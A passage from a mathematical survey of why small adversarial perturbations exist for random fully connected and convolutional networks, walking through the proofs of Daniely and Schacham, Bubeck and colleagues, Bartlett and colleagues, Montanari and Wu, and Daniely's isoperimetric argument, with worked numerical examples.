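A classifier can be robust at a fixed r that is still small relative to the norm of a typical input. In another of their examples, all coordinates lie between −1 and 1, class 1 lies close to the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and class 2 lies close to the plane where the second is zero. A classifier that uses only those two coordinates has a robust risk of little more than 2r in any dimension, but the typical norm of an input grows like √(d/3). For d = 3,072, a risk of about 10% corresponds to r = 0.05, or 0.16% of that norm.

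### Search and fixed inputs

None of these proofs uses a derivative of the classifier, or even assumes that it is continuous. They show that an adversarial example lies within r of x because the neighbourhood of the error set is large enough to include x, but they don't show in which direction to look for it. Shafahi and colleagues therefore list computational hardness among the possible ways around their bounds, since nearby adversarial examples could exist that no practical attack would find. For example, the output of a lookup table with scattered wrong entries is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and useless to an attacker, yet the isoperimetric bound still applies in full. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step along the sign of the gradient was enough to fool their trained networks, which the existence of adversarial examples alone would not lead us to expect.

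The bounds also allow exceptions, and they do not identify which inputs are exceptions. If the weights are random and x is fixed, x could in principle be an exception for every draw of the weights. This cannot happen if the weight distribution is the same in all directions, because averaging over the weights then has the same effect as averaging over rotations of x. In general, though, a result about a given input x requires studying how the random function f behaves near x, starting with the size of its gradient at x relative to the size of f(x).

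## Why one gradient step flips a random fully connected network

The adversarial distance of a linear classifier is |f(x)| divided by the length of its gradient ∇f(x). This gradient is taken with respect to the d input coordinates, not the weights. The same ratio is a good estimate for a nonlinear classifier if the gradient barely changes between x and the boundary. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 used this idea to prove theorems about random fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. In this section, all lengths are ℓ2 and all probabilities are over the weights, with x fixed.

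### The three-part argument

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduce the problem to three conditions. Their own theorem concerns convolutional networks, but the reduction works for any differentiable f. For some constants a and C,

1. |f(x)| ≤ a,
2. ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C,
3. ‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ C/3 for every y within 2a/C of x.

Suppose f(x) is positive, write g for ∇f(x), and move from x in a straight line along −g. At a point y on the way, f falls at the rate ∇f(y)·g/‖g‖ per unit of length. This rate starts at ‖g‖ and, by condition 3, stays within C/3 of ‖g‖, so it is always at least 2C/3. Over a length of 2a/C, the output therefore falls by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3. It started at a or less, so it is now negative. If f(x) is negative, the same step along +g makes it positive.

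This attack computes the gradient once, at x. Daniely and Mehalel's sketch instead uses gradient flow, a path that follows the gradient at each point along the way. Gradient flow works under a weaker condition than condition 3, since it only needs the gradient's length to stay above 2C/3 near x, however the direction changes.

The conditions also give a lower bound on the adversarial distance. Within the ball, the gradient is at most 4/3 as long as it is at x, so any step that changes the label must have length at least ¾ of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. A step along the gradient of slightly more than 3/2 of that ratio is enough to change the label. The ratio therefore estimates the adversarial distance to within a factor of 1.5, and it remains to determine its size in a random network.

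### One hidden layer in numbers

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the ReLU network f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x). They use the same scaling as Montanari and Wu, except that each aᵢ is randomly either 1/√m or −1/√m.

The mean of f(x)² is K(x, x), which is 1/2 for the ReLU. The gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with wᵢ·x > 0 (the active units). About half of the units are active and each wᵢ has length close to 1, so the mean of ‖∇f(x)‖² is also 1/2. Both |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖ have scale √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, and the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is about |z| for a standard normal z, as for the random linear classifier.

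For a ReLU network without biases, f is the linear function y ↦ g·y on the region around x where no unit switches on or off, so f(x) = g·x and the ratio is |g·x|/‖g‖. Given which units are active, the random signs of the aᵢ make g a Gaussian vector with equal variance in every direction. The ratio therefore has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, at any width, except in the rare draws where no unit is active.

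The network differs from a linear function only because units switch on or off as the input moves. A short step v of length r, at right angles to x and chosen before the weights are drawn, turns the input through an angle of about r/√d. Each unit switches with probability equal to that angle divided by π. With d = 3,072 and r = 2, about 1.1% of units switch. Their terms aᵢwᵢ add up to a vector of length about √0.0115 ≈ 0.11, which is 15% of the gradient's length. For a 224 × 224 colour image and the same step length, the gradient changes by about 6%. Both changes are well below the third that condition 3 allows.

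In a ReLU network of this form, the direction h = a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ doesn't depend on the input, and Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof for the ReLU would also work with a step along h instead of the gradient. Moving along h changes f at a rate of about 1/2 per unit of length, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the step has to be about 41% longer. The attacker needs to know the input's label only to decide whether to step along h or in the opposite direction. Bubeck and colleagues connect this to the "universal" perturbations that other researchers had found for trained networks, each of which fools a network on many inputs.

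They also tested the gradient step on random ReLU networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width, using 100 networks and 100 inputs for each architecture. For each input, they looked for the smallest η below 20 at which a step of η∇f(x), in the direction that reduces |f|, changed the sign of f. With one hidden layer and d and m above 50, they found such an η for every input. That success rate alone is weak evidence, because η = 20 allows a step of length 14, twice the norm of an input with d = 50. The average η needed is stronger evidence, because it stayed roughly constant as d and m grew, so the perturbation shrank relative to the input. Deeper networks needed larger d and m before every input flipped.

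Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis, and for random weights it is. But they acknowledge that training can weaken the property. Networks trained on adversarial examples can resist single gradient steps to some extent, although attacks that take several steps still succeed.

### The theorems

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), the first of the three papers, covered deep ReLU networks whose layers shrink quickly and conjectured that the shrinking was unnecessary. Bubeck and colleagues removed this requirement for networks with one hidden layer, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed it for any fixed number ℓ of hidden layers. In the table, δ is the probability of failure, and the perturbation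 sizes leave out constant factors.

| Theorem | Hidden layers | Condition on widths | Probability | Perturbation relative to ‖x‖ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, ReLU | Fixed number | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Tends to 1 | √(log d / d) | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth activation | One | log m small compared with d | 1 − δ | √(log(1/δ) / d) | One step |
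| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU | One | From about log⁶ d up to about exp(d^0.24) | 1 − δ | √(log(1/δ) / d) | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues, ReLU | Fixed number ℓ | Narrowest at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | 1 − δ | √(log(1/δ) / d), times a factor exponential in ℓ | One step |

A "smooth" activation here is a nonconstant function that is Lipschitz and has a Lipschitz derivative. The results for smooth activations require ‖x‖ to be of order √d, while the ReLU results hold for any nonzero input. Bubeck and colleagues add that their proofs extend to normally distributed aᵢ and to networks with biases.

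### The output and the gradient at x

The first two conditions concern a single point, and standard concentration inequalities are enough to prove them. Bernstein's inequality covers sums of m independent variables with mean zero and tails that are not too heavy. If each variable X satisfies E|X|^q ≤ (q!/2)·s²·b^(q−2) for every whole number q ≥ 2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sum is at most

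√(2s²m ln(1/δ)) + b ln(1/δ).

The first term is what one would expect if the sum were Gaussian, and the second pays for the heavier tails.

For the output, the variables in the inequality are the terms ±σ(wᵢ·x). Since |σ(t)| ≤ |t|, the inequality applies with s = b = 1, and dividing the sum by √m gives |f(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ))·(1 + √(ln(2/δ)/m)). With m = 1,000 and δ = 1%, this bound is 3.5. In 99% of draws, |f(x)| actually stays below about 1.8, so the bound is about twice as large as it needs to be.

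We can bound the gradient's length by splitting each wᵢ into a component along x and a component at right angles to x. The second component is independent of wᵢ·x, and therefore of whether unit i is active. Given which units are active, the part of the gradient at right angles to x is a Gaussian vector in d − 1 dimensions, and each of its coordinates has variance equal to the active fraction divided by d. With high probability, the active fraction is near 1/2 by Bernstein's inequality, and the vector's length is near its typical value by a similar inequality for sums of squared normal variables. For m = 1,000 and d = 3,072, the explicit bound in Bubeck and colleagues puts the gradient's length above 0.48 with probability 99%, compared with a typical length of 0.71.

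### Layers that shrink

Condition 3 is harder because it concerns every point near x. The attacker picks the step after seeing the weights, so it isn't enough to show that a step fixed in advance leaves the gradient nearly unchanged. Daniely and Schacham proved only the weaker property required for gradient flow, which is a lower bound on the gradient's length throughout a ball around x.

At any point y, the gradient of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. A matrix is c-surjective if it maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of radius c. The proof below assumes ‖x‖ = √d.

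1. Suppose that a random matrix has far fewer rows than columns. Then, with overwhelming probability, it stays c-surjective for some constant c whichever columns one deletes, as long as a fifth of them remain.
2. At x, about half of the units in each layer are active. At least two-fifths receive an input above some positive constant.
3. Each layer stretches distances by at most a constant factor. If y lies within a constant times √(log d) of x, every layer's input also moves by at most a constant times √(log d). Switching off one of the units from step 2 uses up a constant amount of squared distance, so the move can switch off only about log d of them. More than a fifth of the units stay active in every layer.
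4. Every matrix in the product is therefore c-surjective at y, and the product of t matrices is cᵗ-surjective. The product is a single row, the gradient, and for a single row this means that its length is at least cᵗ.
5. With high probability |f(x)| is at most √(log d). A flow of length √(log d)/cᵗ is enough to change the sign.

(The printed theorem only asks the last hidden layer's width to grow without bound. Step 3 needs it to grow faster than log d, which the paper does assume in the theorem that the proof relies on.)

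Step 1 relies on the layers shrinking. A matrix with more rows than columns maps into a space with more dimensions than its input, so its image cannot contain a ball, and the argument fails at the first layer that widens. With one hidden layer, the theorem covers only networks whose width is a vanishing fraction of d, which excludes most networks of practical interest and all networks near the infinite-width limit.

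Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks, which their theorem does not cover. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in every hidden layer, to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, then used gradient descent to attack 1,000 examples scaled to norm 28. A perturbation with a norm of a few units was enough to change the classification of most examples. This matches the order of magnitude predicted for random weights, but it is roughly a tenth of the input's norm, which is not especially small.

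### Every nearby point at once

For wider networks, Bubeck and colleagues proved condition 3 itself. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with a unit vector u, so they had to bound

u·(∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v))

for every unit vector u and every step v of length at most r. For one fixed pair (u, v), this is again a sum of m independent terms with mean zero. If the activation is smooth and L is the Lipschitz constant of its derivative, Bernstein's inequality bounds it by about (4rL/d)·√(ln(1/δ)), which is far smaller than the gradient.

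There are infinitely many pairs, so the proof uses a net, a finite set of pairs that comes within a small distance ε of every pair. Bubeck and colleagues take ε = 1/m, and the net then has at most (10rm)^(2d) members. For d = 3,072, m = 1,000 and r = 2, that is about 10^26,400. The union bound says that the probability of any failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so each of these must be smaller than δ by a factor of that size. This sounds hopeless, but Bernstein's inequality contains only the square root of the logarithm of the failure probability. The logarithm of the net's size is 2d ln(10rm), and putting it in place of ln(1/δ) raises the bound from order rL/d to order

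rL·√(ln(rm)/d).

For large d this is still small compared with the gradient, provided that ln m is small compared with d. This condition limits the network's width. It arises because the proof handles the gaps between members of the net with a crude bound on how fast the inner product can vary. That bound grows like √m, so a wider network needs a finer net, which has more members. The limit is not evidence that very wide networks are more robust. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a better argument would remove the limit for smooth activations, and Montanari and Wu later removed it.

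The ReLU adds a difficulty because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient of f jumps whenever a unit switches, however short the move. Bubeck and colleagues handle the gaps between the net's points by counting switches. The chance that a given unit switches somewhere within ε of a given point in the net is only about 2ε. With ε of order 1/m⁴, they show that at most 4d units switch within ε of any point in the net. Together, these units change the gradient by at most about √(d/m), up to logarithms, which is small if m is well above d.

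Narrower networks need a separate argument, which extends the one by Daniely and Schacham. Few units have an input close to zero at x. The others can switch only if their inputs change substantially, and the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector limits how many can do so at once. An earlier version of the paper lacked this case and left open the widths around m = d.

The explicit constants make these bounds useless in ordinary dimensions. For smooth activations, the proof bounds the step by 64·√(ln(1/δ))/s³, where s² is the mean squared derivative of the activation and is at most 1. With δ = 1%, this is at least 137, more than twice the norm of a CIFAR-10 image. By comparison, the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ has a median of about 0.67 for the ReLU. For the ReLU with m above d, the bound on the gradient's change exceeds the gradient until d reaches about 10²⁰, even for r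 = 1. So the theorems establish how the distance scales with d, but the evidence that this scaling already holds at d = 50 comes from the experiments.

### The narrowest layer

With several hidden layers, the on/off pattern in each layer depends on all the weights below it. Bartlett and colleagues remove this dependence by proving that, for a fixed x, the gradient has the same distribution as if a fair coin decided whether each unit is active, independently of the weights. The gradient then behaves like a product of independent Gaussian matrices with about half of their rows set to zero, so its direction is uniformly random given its length. Since f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ again has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, at every depth. Bartlett and colleagues get a factor exponential in ℓ partly because they bound the two quantities separately, with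 |f(x)| at most of order 2^ℓ·√(log(1/δ)) and the gradient's length at least 1/2^(ℓ+1).

For nearby points, they write ∇f(x) − ∇f(y) as a sum with one term per hidden layer. The term for layer j is a product of three factors:

- the map from layer j to the output, with the on/off patterns that x produces,
- the difference between the two patterns in layer j, followed by that layer's weights,
- the map from the input to the layer below j, with the patterns that y produces.

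Each term must be small for every y in the ball, so the proof needs a net again. The size of a net for a ball in the input space is exponential in d, but the concentration inequalities for a layer of n units fail with probability exponentially small only in n. If n is much smaller than d, a union bound over such a net gives no useful bound.

The narrow layer that causes this problem also allows a smaller net. After a layer of n units, the image of the whole ball lies in n dimensions, so the size of a net for it is exponential only in n. The layers above have at least n units each, until the next layer that is narrower still, so their failure probabilities are small enough for a union bound over the net, with the loss of a logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new net at each layer that is narrower than all earlier ones. With an input of 3,072 coordinates and hidden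 layers of 5,000, 200, 1,000 and 50 units, the first net would cover the input ball and be used for the layer of 5,000. The second would start at the layer of 200 and be used for the layer of 1,000, and the third would start at the layer of 50.

Within each stretch, the proof has two cases. If layer j isn't much wider than the narrowest layer before it, only a small fraction of its units can switch, and the map from those units to the output is weak. This argument follows Daniely and Schacham. If layer j is much wider, the proof adapts the argument for wide networks with one hidden layer. Widths may rise and fall in any order, as long as each is at most a fixed power of any other.

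The logarithmic factors accumulate from layer to layer, so the hypothesis compares the narrowest width with a power of the logarithm of the widest. In the proof, that power is 240ℓ. With one hidden layer, equal widths and the unspecified constant set to 1, the condition first holds at widths of about 10⁷⁸¹. Like the bounds for one hidden layer, this result is asymptotic, but it also shows that the effect requires neither shrinking layers nor a single hidden layer.

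The result requires some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues also consider random ReLU networks with at least d³ hidden layers, all of the same width, between (ℓd)²⁰ and exp(√ℓ). With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between the outputs at any two points of the unit sphere is at most a constant times √(log d / d). For large d, the output therefore has the same sign everywhere on the sphere. Rescaling an input doesn't change its label, so the network gives every nonzero input the same label and has no adversarial examples.

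Even here, the gradient at a given x points in a uniformly random direction, and |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ still predicts a change of label within a few units. The prediction is wrong because condition 3 fails. The function must rise and fall on such a fine scale that the linear approximation at x breaks down long before the predicted boundary.

A rough calculation that passes the ReLU kernel through ℓ layers suggests that the slope at x persists over an angle of order 1/ℓ. Changing the label takes an angle of about 1/√d, so the three-part argument should hold while the number of layers is well below √d and fail well before it reaches d³. Bartlett and colleagues prove nothing between the two extremes, and list how sensitivity declines with depth as an open question.

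## Gaussian conditioning and networks of any width

The theorems for random networks with wide hidden layers still required that width grow no faster than almost exponentially with d. Bubeck and colleagues thought that networks beyond this limit might behave differently, and Bartlett and colleagues also left the case of very wide networks open. Montanari and Wu, who removed the limit, found it "somewhat puzzling". Two-layer networks close to their linearisation at the random starting weights generalise much like the infinite-width kernel once they have more parameters than training examples, so it would be odd if exponentially wide networks generalised like narrower ones but resisted attacks better.

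The limit on width came from proving that the gradient hardly changes anywhere in a ball around x. But a gradient attack moves x to only one other point, x′ = x − τs∇f(x), where τ is the sign of f(x) and s > 0 sets the step size. Montanari and Wu work out the joint distribution of f(x) and f(x′) over the random weights. This is difficult because x′ depends on the same weights that the network then applies to it. If x′ were fixed in advance, a routine use of the central limit theorem would be enough.

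### Splitting the weights

For a network with one hidden layer, let W be the m × d matrix whose rows are w₁, …, wₘ. The inputs to the hidden units are the entries of g = Wx, which are independent standard normal variables because ‖x‖₂ = √d. The gradient is Wᵀb, where b has entries bᵢ = aᵢσ′(gᵢ).

Gaussian conditioning uses the fact that b depends on W only through g. If b were independent of W, the gradient for a given b would be a Gaussian vector whose coordinates have variance ‖b‖₂²/d.

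1. Split each wᵢ into a part along x and a part at right angles to x, as Bubeck and colleagues did to bound the gradient's length. In matrix form, W = gxᵀ/d + W⊥, with W⊥ independent of g.
2. Fix g and the output weights aᵢ. This fixes b and leaves the distribution of W⊥ unchanged.
3. Substitute the split into Wᵀb to get ∇f(x) = (g·b/d)x + W⊥ᵀb. The last term is now a Gaussian vector at right angles to x, with variance ‖b‖₂²/d in every direction.

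The part of the gradient along x has length |g·b|/√d. The sum g·b has m terms of size about 1/√m with random signs, so it is of order 1. When m is large, ‖b‖₂² is close to E[σ′(z)²] for a standard normal z. For the ReLU with d = 3,072, the part along x has a typical length of 0.013, compared with 0.71 for the Gaussian part.

Montanari and Wu carry the same conditioning on to the output at x′.

### The output after the step

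At x′ the hidden units receive g − τsWWᵀb. The matrix W appears twice, once in computing the gradient and once in passing the altered input through the network. Montanari and Wu therefore condition again, this time on the vector W⊥ᵀb, and replace the part of W⊥ that this vector leaves undetermined with a fresh Gaussian matrix. The input to unit i becomes

(1 − μ)gᵢ − λaᵢσ′(gᵢ) − γuᵢ,

where the uᵢ are new independent standard normal variables, μ is of order s/d, λ is close to τs, and γ is close to s‖b‖₂/√d.

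Suppose that the network is a ReLU network with d = 3,072 and m = 100,000, and that s = 4, which makes the step about 2.8 long. The noise γuᵢ moves each unit's input by about 0.05. These moves are unrelated to the output weights, so they mostly cancel, and together they change f by only about 0.04. The factor 1 − μ changes f by less than 0.001. The term λaᵢσ′(gᵢ) moves an active unit by only about 0.013, less than the noise does, but every such move pushes f towards the opposite sign. Unit i contributes −τs·aᵢ²σ′(gᵢ)², and the total is about −2τ. In general,

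f(x′) ≈ f(x) − τs·E[σ′(z)²].

The coefficients μ, λ and γ depend on the weights, so f(x′) is not a sum of independent terms, and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply. Montanari and Wu therefore consider all small values of μ, λ/√m and γ at once. For each fixed triple of values, the change in f is a sum of m independent terms. A uniform version of the central limit theorem shows that the random fluctuations of these sums converge jointly to a continuous Gaussian process indexed by the triple. Because this process is continuous and is zero when all three values are zero, the fluctuation is small when they are small, as they are for large d and m. Stein's lemma, which states that E[z·h(z)] = E[h′(z)] for a standard normal z, gives the average change, −τs·E[σ′(z)²].

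The proof requires uniform control over only three numbers, whatever d and m are. The earlier proofs required that control over every direction and every short step, so their nets had to become finer as the network widened. In this proof, extra width only makes the central limit approximation more accurate.

The argument shows that f is close to linear along the gradient, but not how f behaves in other directions. A closer adversarial example could lie in one of those directions, so the argument bounds the adversarial distance from above but not from below. The earlier proofs give both bounds because they establish a stronger property, that the gradient is nearly constant throughout a ball.

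### Why the step has to grow

The theorem for one hidden layer requires an activation that is continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere. The derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. These conditions cover the ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and every nonconstant polynomial. (Read literally, they also admit the Cantor function, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so that the attack never moves. The abstract of the paper asks for local Lipschitz continuity, which rules it out.)

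Fix an input with ‖x‖₂ = √d and any sequence that grows to infinity with d, however slowly. Then there are step sizes s that stay below the sequence and for which, as d and m grow at any relative rates,

- the relative perturbation ‖x′ − x‖₂/‖x‖₂ tends to zero in probability,
- the probability over the weights that f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs tends to one.

No fixed step size would achieve the second limit. The output f(x) tends to a normal variable with mean zero and variance E[σ(z)²], and a step of size s changes the sign of f(x) only if |f(x)| is below s·E[σ′(z)²]. For the ReLU, both expectations are 1/2, so the step has to be about |z| long. Since |z| exceeds 3 in 0.27% of cases, the success probability with steps of length 3 tends to 99.73% as d grows.

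| Step length | Limiting success probability, ReLU | Relative to ‖x‖₂, d = 3,072 | Relative to ‖x‖₂, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 1.8% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 3.6% | 0.52% |
| 3 | 99.73% | 5.4% | 0.77% |
| 4 | 99.994% | 7.2% | 1.03% |

To make the success probability approach one, Montanari and Wu keep s constant until d is large enough for that probability to exceed 1 − 1/n, then switch to the larger value for n + 1. They can delay each switch as long as they like, so s can grow arbitrarily slowly. In practice, s doesn't need to grow much, since a step of length 6 fails in only about two cases in a billion.

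For other activations, the required length is |z|·√(E[σ(z)²]/E[σ′(z)²]). Its median is 0.62 for the hyperbolic tangent, slightly below the 0.67 for the ReLU and the random linear classifier. Activations that oscillate more make the attack easier. For example, the Hermite polynomial of degree p (t² − 1 for p = 2, t³ − 3t for p = 3) gives a required length of |z|/√p. Bubeck and colleagues singled out these activations because their infinite-width limits are spherical spin glasses, random functions that physicists and probabilists have studied in detail.

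### Explicit rates

For Lipschitz activations, Montanari and Wu replace the uniform central limit theorem, which does not give a rate, with an explicit estimate. For a small number ξ, they take a step size of order √(ln(1/ξ)). If d is at least of order ln(1/ξ)/ξ and m is at least a power of ln(1/ξ), the attack fails with probability at most 3ξ, plus a constant times (d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4)), plus smaller terms.

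The fourth roots make this bound very weak. For an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, the fourth-root terms are multiplied by 2C₀, where C₀ is an unspecified constant. Even if C₀ were 1 and d and m were equal, each would have to exceed about 26 billion for these terms to total less than 1%. Some of the weakness comes from simplifying the lemma behind the theorem, which has terms of order s/√d and s/√m instead. More comes from Markov's inequality, which the proof uses to turn the expected size of the fluctuation into a probability.

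Where the earlier theorems apply, they give far smaller failure probabilities. For smooth activations and a width of d², Bubeck and colleagues' theorem allows a failure probability as small as exp(−c√d) for some constant c > 0, but the perturbation must then be longer.

### Several hidden layers

Montanari and Wu prove the same two limits for any fixed number of hidden layers, each of which may have its own activation. The widths must all tend to infinity, but they can grow at any relative rates, so the proof doesn't need Bartlett and colleagues' condition that the narrowest layer's width be at least a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's.

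The proof goes up the network one layer at a time. Each weight matrix between two hidden layers multiplies the lower layer's outputs in the forward pass, and its transpose multiplies the gradient in the backward pass. Conditioning on both products leaves the rest of the matrix random and independent of them. So the inputs to layer j at x′ equal those at x, slightly rescaled, minus λⱼ times the gradient of f with respect to those inputs, plus a small amount of fresh noise.

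When f(x) is positive, λ₁ is close to s. Each later λⱼ is at least a positive multiple of the one before plus a random term whose distribution doesn't depend on s, apart from a vanishing error. A large enough s therefore makes the last coefficient large with probability close to one, and the output changes sign. Because of the random terms, the proof gives no formula for the success probability at a fixed step size, and the paper proves no explicit rate for several layers.

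The number of layers must stay fixed as d grows. Montanari and Wu say that subexponential depth is a necessary assumption in general, and cite the ReLU networks of Bartlett and colleagues, which give every input the same label. But those networks need only about d³ layers, so depth must be limited much more tightly than to subexponential growth.

Montanari and Wu also point out that such an example depends on the labels being imbalanced. If each label covers a substantial share of the sphere, the isoperimetric inequality implies that most inputs have adversarial examples nearby, at any depth. They leave open whether a single gradient step would find these adversarial examples, because the random function becomes rougher as the network deepens.

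### The infinite-width limit

The theorem allows m to grow arbitrarily fast relative to d, so one can let m go to infinity first. The network then becomes a Gaussian process, and Montanari and Wu state in their introduction that their results also apply to Gaussian processes. Taking this limit requires care because x′ depends on f, so convergence at a fixed set of inputs is not enough.

For one hidden layer of ReLUs, applying the conditioning directly to the Gaussian process avoids the problem. The values f(x) and f(y) and the gradient ∇f(x) are jointly Gaussian for every y. Once f(x) and ∇f(x) are given, x′ is a fixed point, and f(x′) is a normal variable whose mean and variance follow from the kernel. Let G be the length of the part of the gradient at right angles to x, and take a step of length r along that part, in the direction that reduces |f|. The step turns the input through the angle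 θ = arctan(r/√d), and f(x′) has

mean (1 + (tan θ − θ)/π)·f(x) − τr(1 − θ/π)·G

and variance of about 0.21·tan³θ.

A perfectly linear function would have mean f(x) − τrG and variance zero. For d = 3,072 and r = 3, the actual drop is 1.7% smaller than the linear one, and the standard deviation is 0.006, compared with a typical output of 0.71. The attack fails in about 0.32% of draws, versus 0.27% in the limit of large d. In this case the asymptotic theory is accurate at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, although the explicit rate for finite networks gives no guarantee at that size.

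The result covers the Gaussian processes that are limits of fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves that these limits exist when d and the depth stay fixed while the widths grow. Montanari and Wu keep the activation and the depth fixed as d increases, so for two inputs of norm √d, the limiting kernel is the same function of the angle between them for every d.

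Other kernels can behave differently. A standard choice in statistics is K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖₂²/(2q²)), where q is the distance over which the function varies. If q = d, the gradient typically has length 1/√d, and the median adversarial distance is about two-thirds of the norm of x. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) lists Gaussian process limits for recurrent networks, transformers and graph networks, each with its own kernel. The theorem does not cover these networks or convolutional networks, which Daniely and Mehalel describe as the usual choice for images.

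## Rotational symmetry, Fourier analysis and convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image. Its input is a grid of n positions, each holding a vector of c numbers, one per channel, so d = cn. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions and three channels, while hidden layers often have dozens or hundreds of channels. At each position, the layer takes the channel vectors from a small window, often 3 × 3 positions, multiplies them by a weight matrix and applies the activation. The proofs for fully connected networks rely on the hidden units in a layer being independent when the input is fixed. In a convolutional layer, hidden units at different positions are not independent, because every window uses the same matrix.

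Two existence results apply to random convolutional networks. One uses only the symmetry of the first layer's weights, and the other again uses the gradient. Both measure length in the ℓ2 norm and take probabilities over the weights, with x fixed.

### Rotating every channel vector

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the channel vector at position i. The group SO(c) consists of the rotations in c dimensions, which are the c × c orthogonal matrices with determinant 1. A rotation U acts on the input by rotating every channel vector in the same way, so Ux = (Ux₁, …, Uxₙ). The orbit of x is the set of Ux for all U in SO(c).

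Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, considers a network without biases whose first layer is a random convolution. That layer's weight matrix W must have the same distribution as WQ for every orthogonal matrix Q, which holds for independent Gaussian weights and for random orthogonal matrices. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as they are independent of W. Every activation must be odd, meaning that σ(−t) = −σ(t), which allows the hyperbolic tangent but excludes the ReLU. The number c must be even.

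Let ‖x‖_sp be the spectral norm of the c × n matrix with columns x₁, …, xₙ, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Then, with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−τ²/32),

either f(x) = 0 or f has a different sign at some point within τ‖x‖_sp/√(c − 2) of x. For most models of random weights, f(x) = 0 has probability zero or close to it.

The proof relies on concentration of measure on SO(c), where the distance between two rotations U and V is the Frobenius norm ‖U − V‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of U − V. If a function on SO(c) changes by no more than the distance between its arguments, the probability that it falls s or more below its mean is at most exp(−(c − 2)s²/8). Meckes (2021), in *Random Matrices from the Classical Compact Groups*, credits this kind of result to Gromov and Milman and derives it from curvature. The curvature of SO(c)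 grows in proportion to c, and a positively curved space concentrates at least as strongly as a sphere of the same dimension and curvature.

1. Rotating all the channel vectors in a window has the same effect as multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the distribution of W unchanged. The random function y ↦ f(Uy) therefore has the same distribution as f. So one can fix the network and replace x by a uniformly random point on its orbit.
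2. With odd activations and no biases, f(−y) = −f(y). When c is even, reversing the sign of every coordinate is itself a rotation, so the orbit contains −y whenever it contains y. The regions where f is positive and negative therefore take up equal shares of the orbit.
3. Let A be the set of rotations U with f(Ux) ≤ 0, which has probability at least 1/2. The function max(0, ε − distance to A) equals ε on A, so its mean is at least ε/2. At rotations farther than ε from A it is zero, at least ε/2 below the mean. By concentration, such rotations have probability at most exp(−(c − 2)ε²/32).
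4. Since ‖Ux − Vx‖ ≤ ‖U − V‖·‖x‖_sp, a rotation step of length ε moves the input by at most ε‖x‖_sp. Setting ε = τ/√(c − 2) and repeating step 3 for the other sign gives the theorem.

Step 1 turns a probability over the weights at a fixed input into a probability over inputs for a fixed network, which is the setting of the isoperimetric bounds for arbitrary classifiers. It also explains why depth doesn't matter here. The very deep ReLU networks of Bartlett and colleagues have no adversarial examples because they give every input the same label, and an odd function can't do that unless it is zero everywhere. But the proof doesn't use the gradient, so it doesn't show how to find the adversarial example, as Daniely acknowledges.

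Step 2 needs c to be even. With three channels, the determinant of the channel vectors at three chosen positions changes sign when x becomes −x, but no rotation changes it. This odd function has the same sign on the whole orbit, so moving along the orbit never changes the label.

### The size of the bound

A 95% guarantee requires 2exp(−τ²/32) = 0.05, or τ ≈ 10.9. The ratio ‖x‖_sp/‖x‖ then determines the relative distance. The ratio is 1 if all the channel vectors are parallel. Its smallest possible value is 1/√min(c, n), which it takes when the vectors are spread evenly over as many directions as possible.

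| Input to the first layer | c | n | 95% bound, parallel channel vectors | 95% bound, evenly spread | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, fully connected layer | 3,072 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 8 × 8 positions, 512 channels | 512 | 64 | 48% | 6.0% | 0.55% |
| 32 × 32 positions, 64 channels | 64 | 1,024 | 138% | 17% | 0.39% |

A bound of 100% or more is trivial, because f(0) = 0 for every odd network, so the decision boundary is never farther from an input than the origin is.

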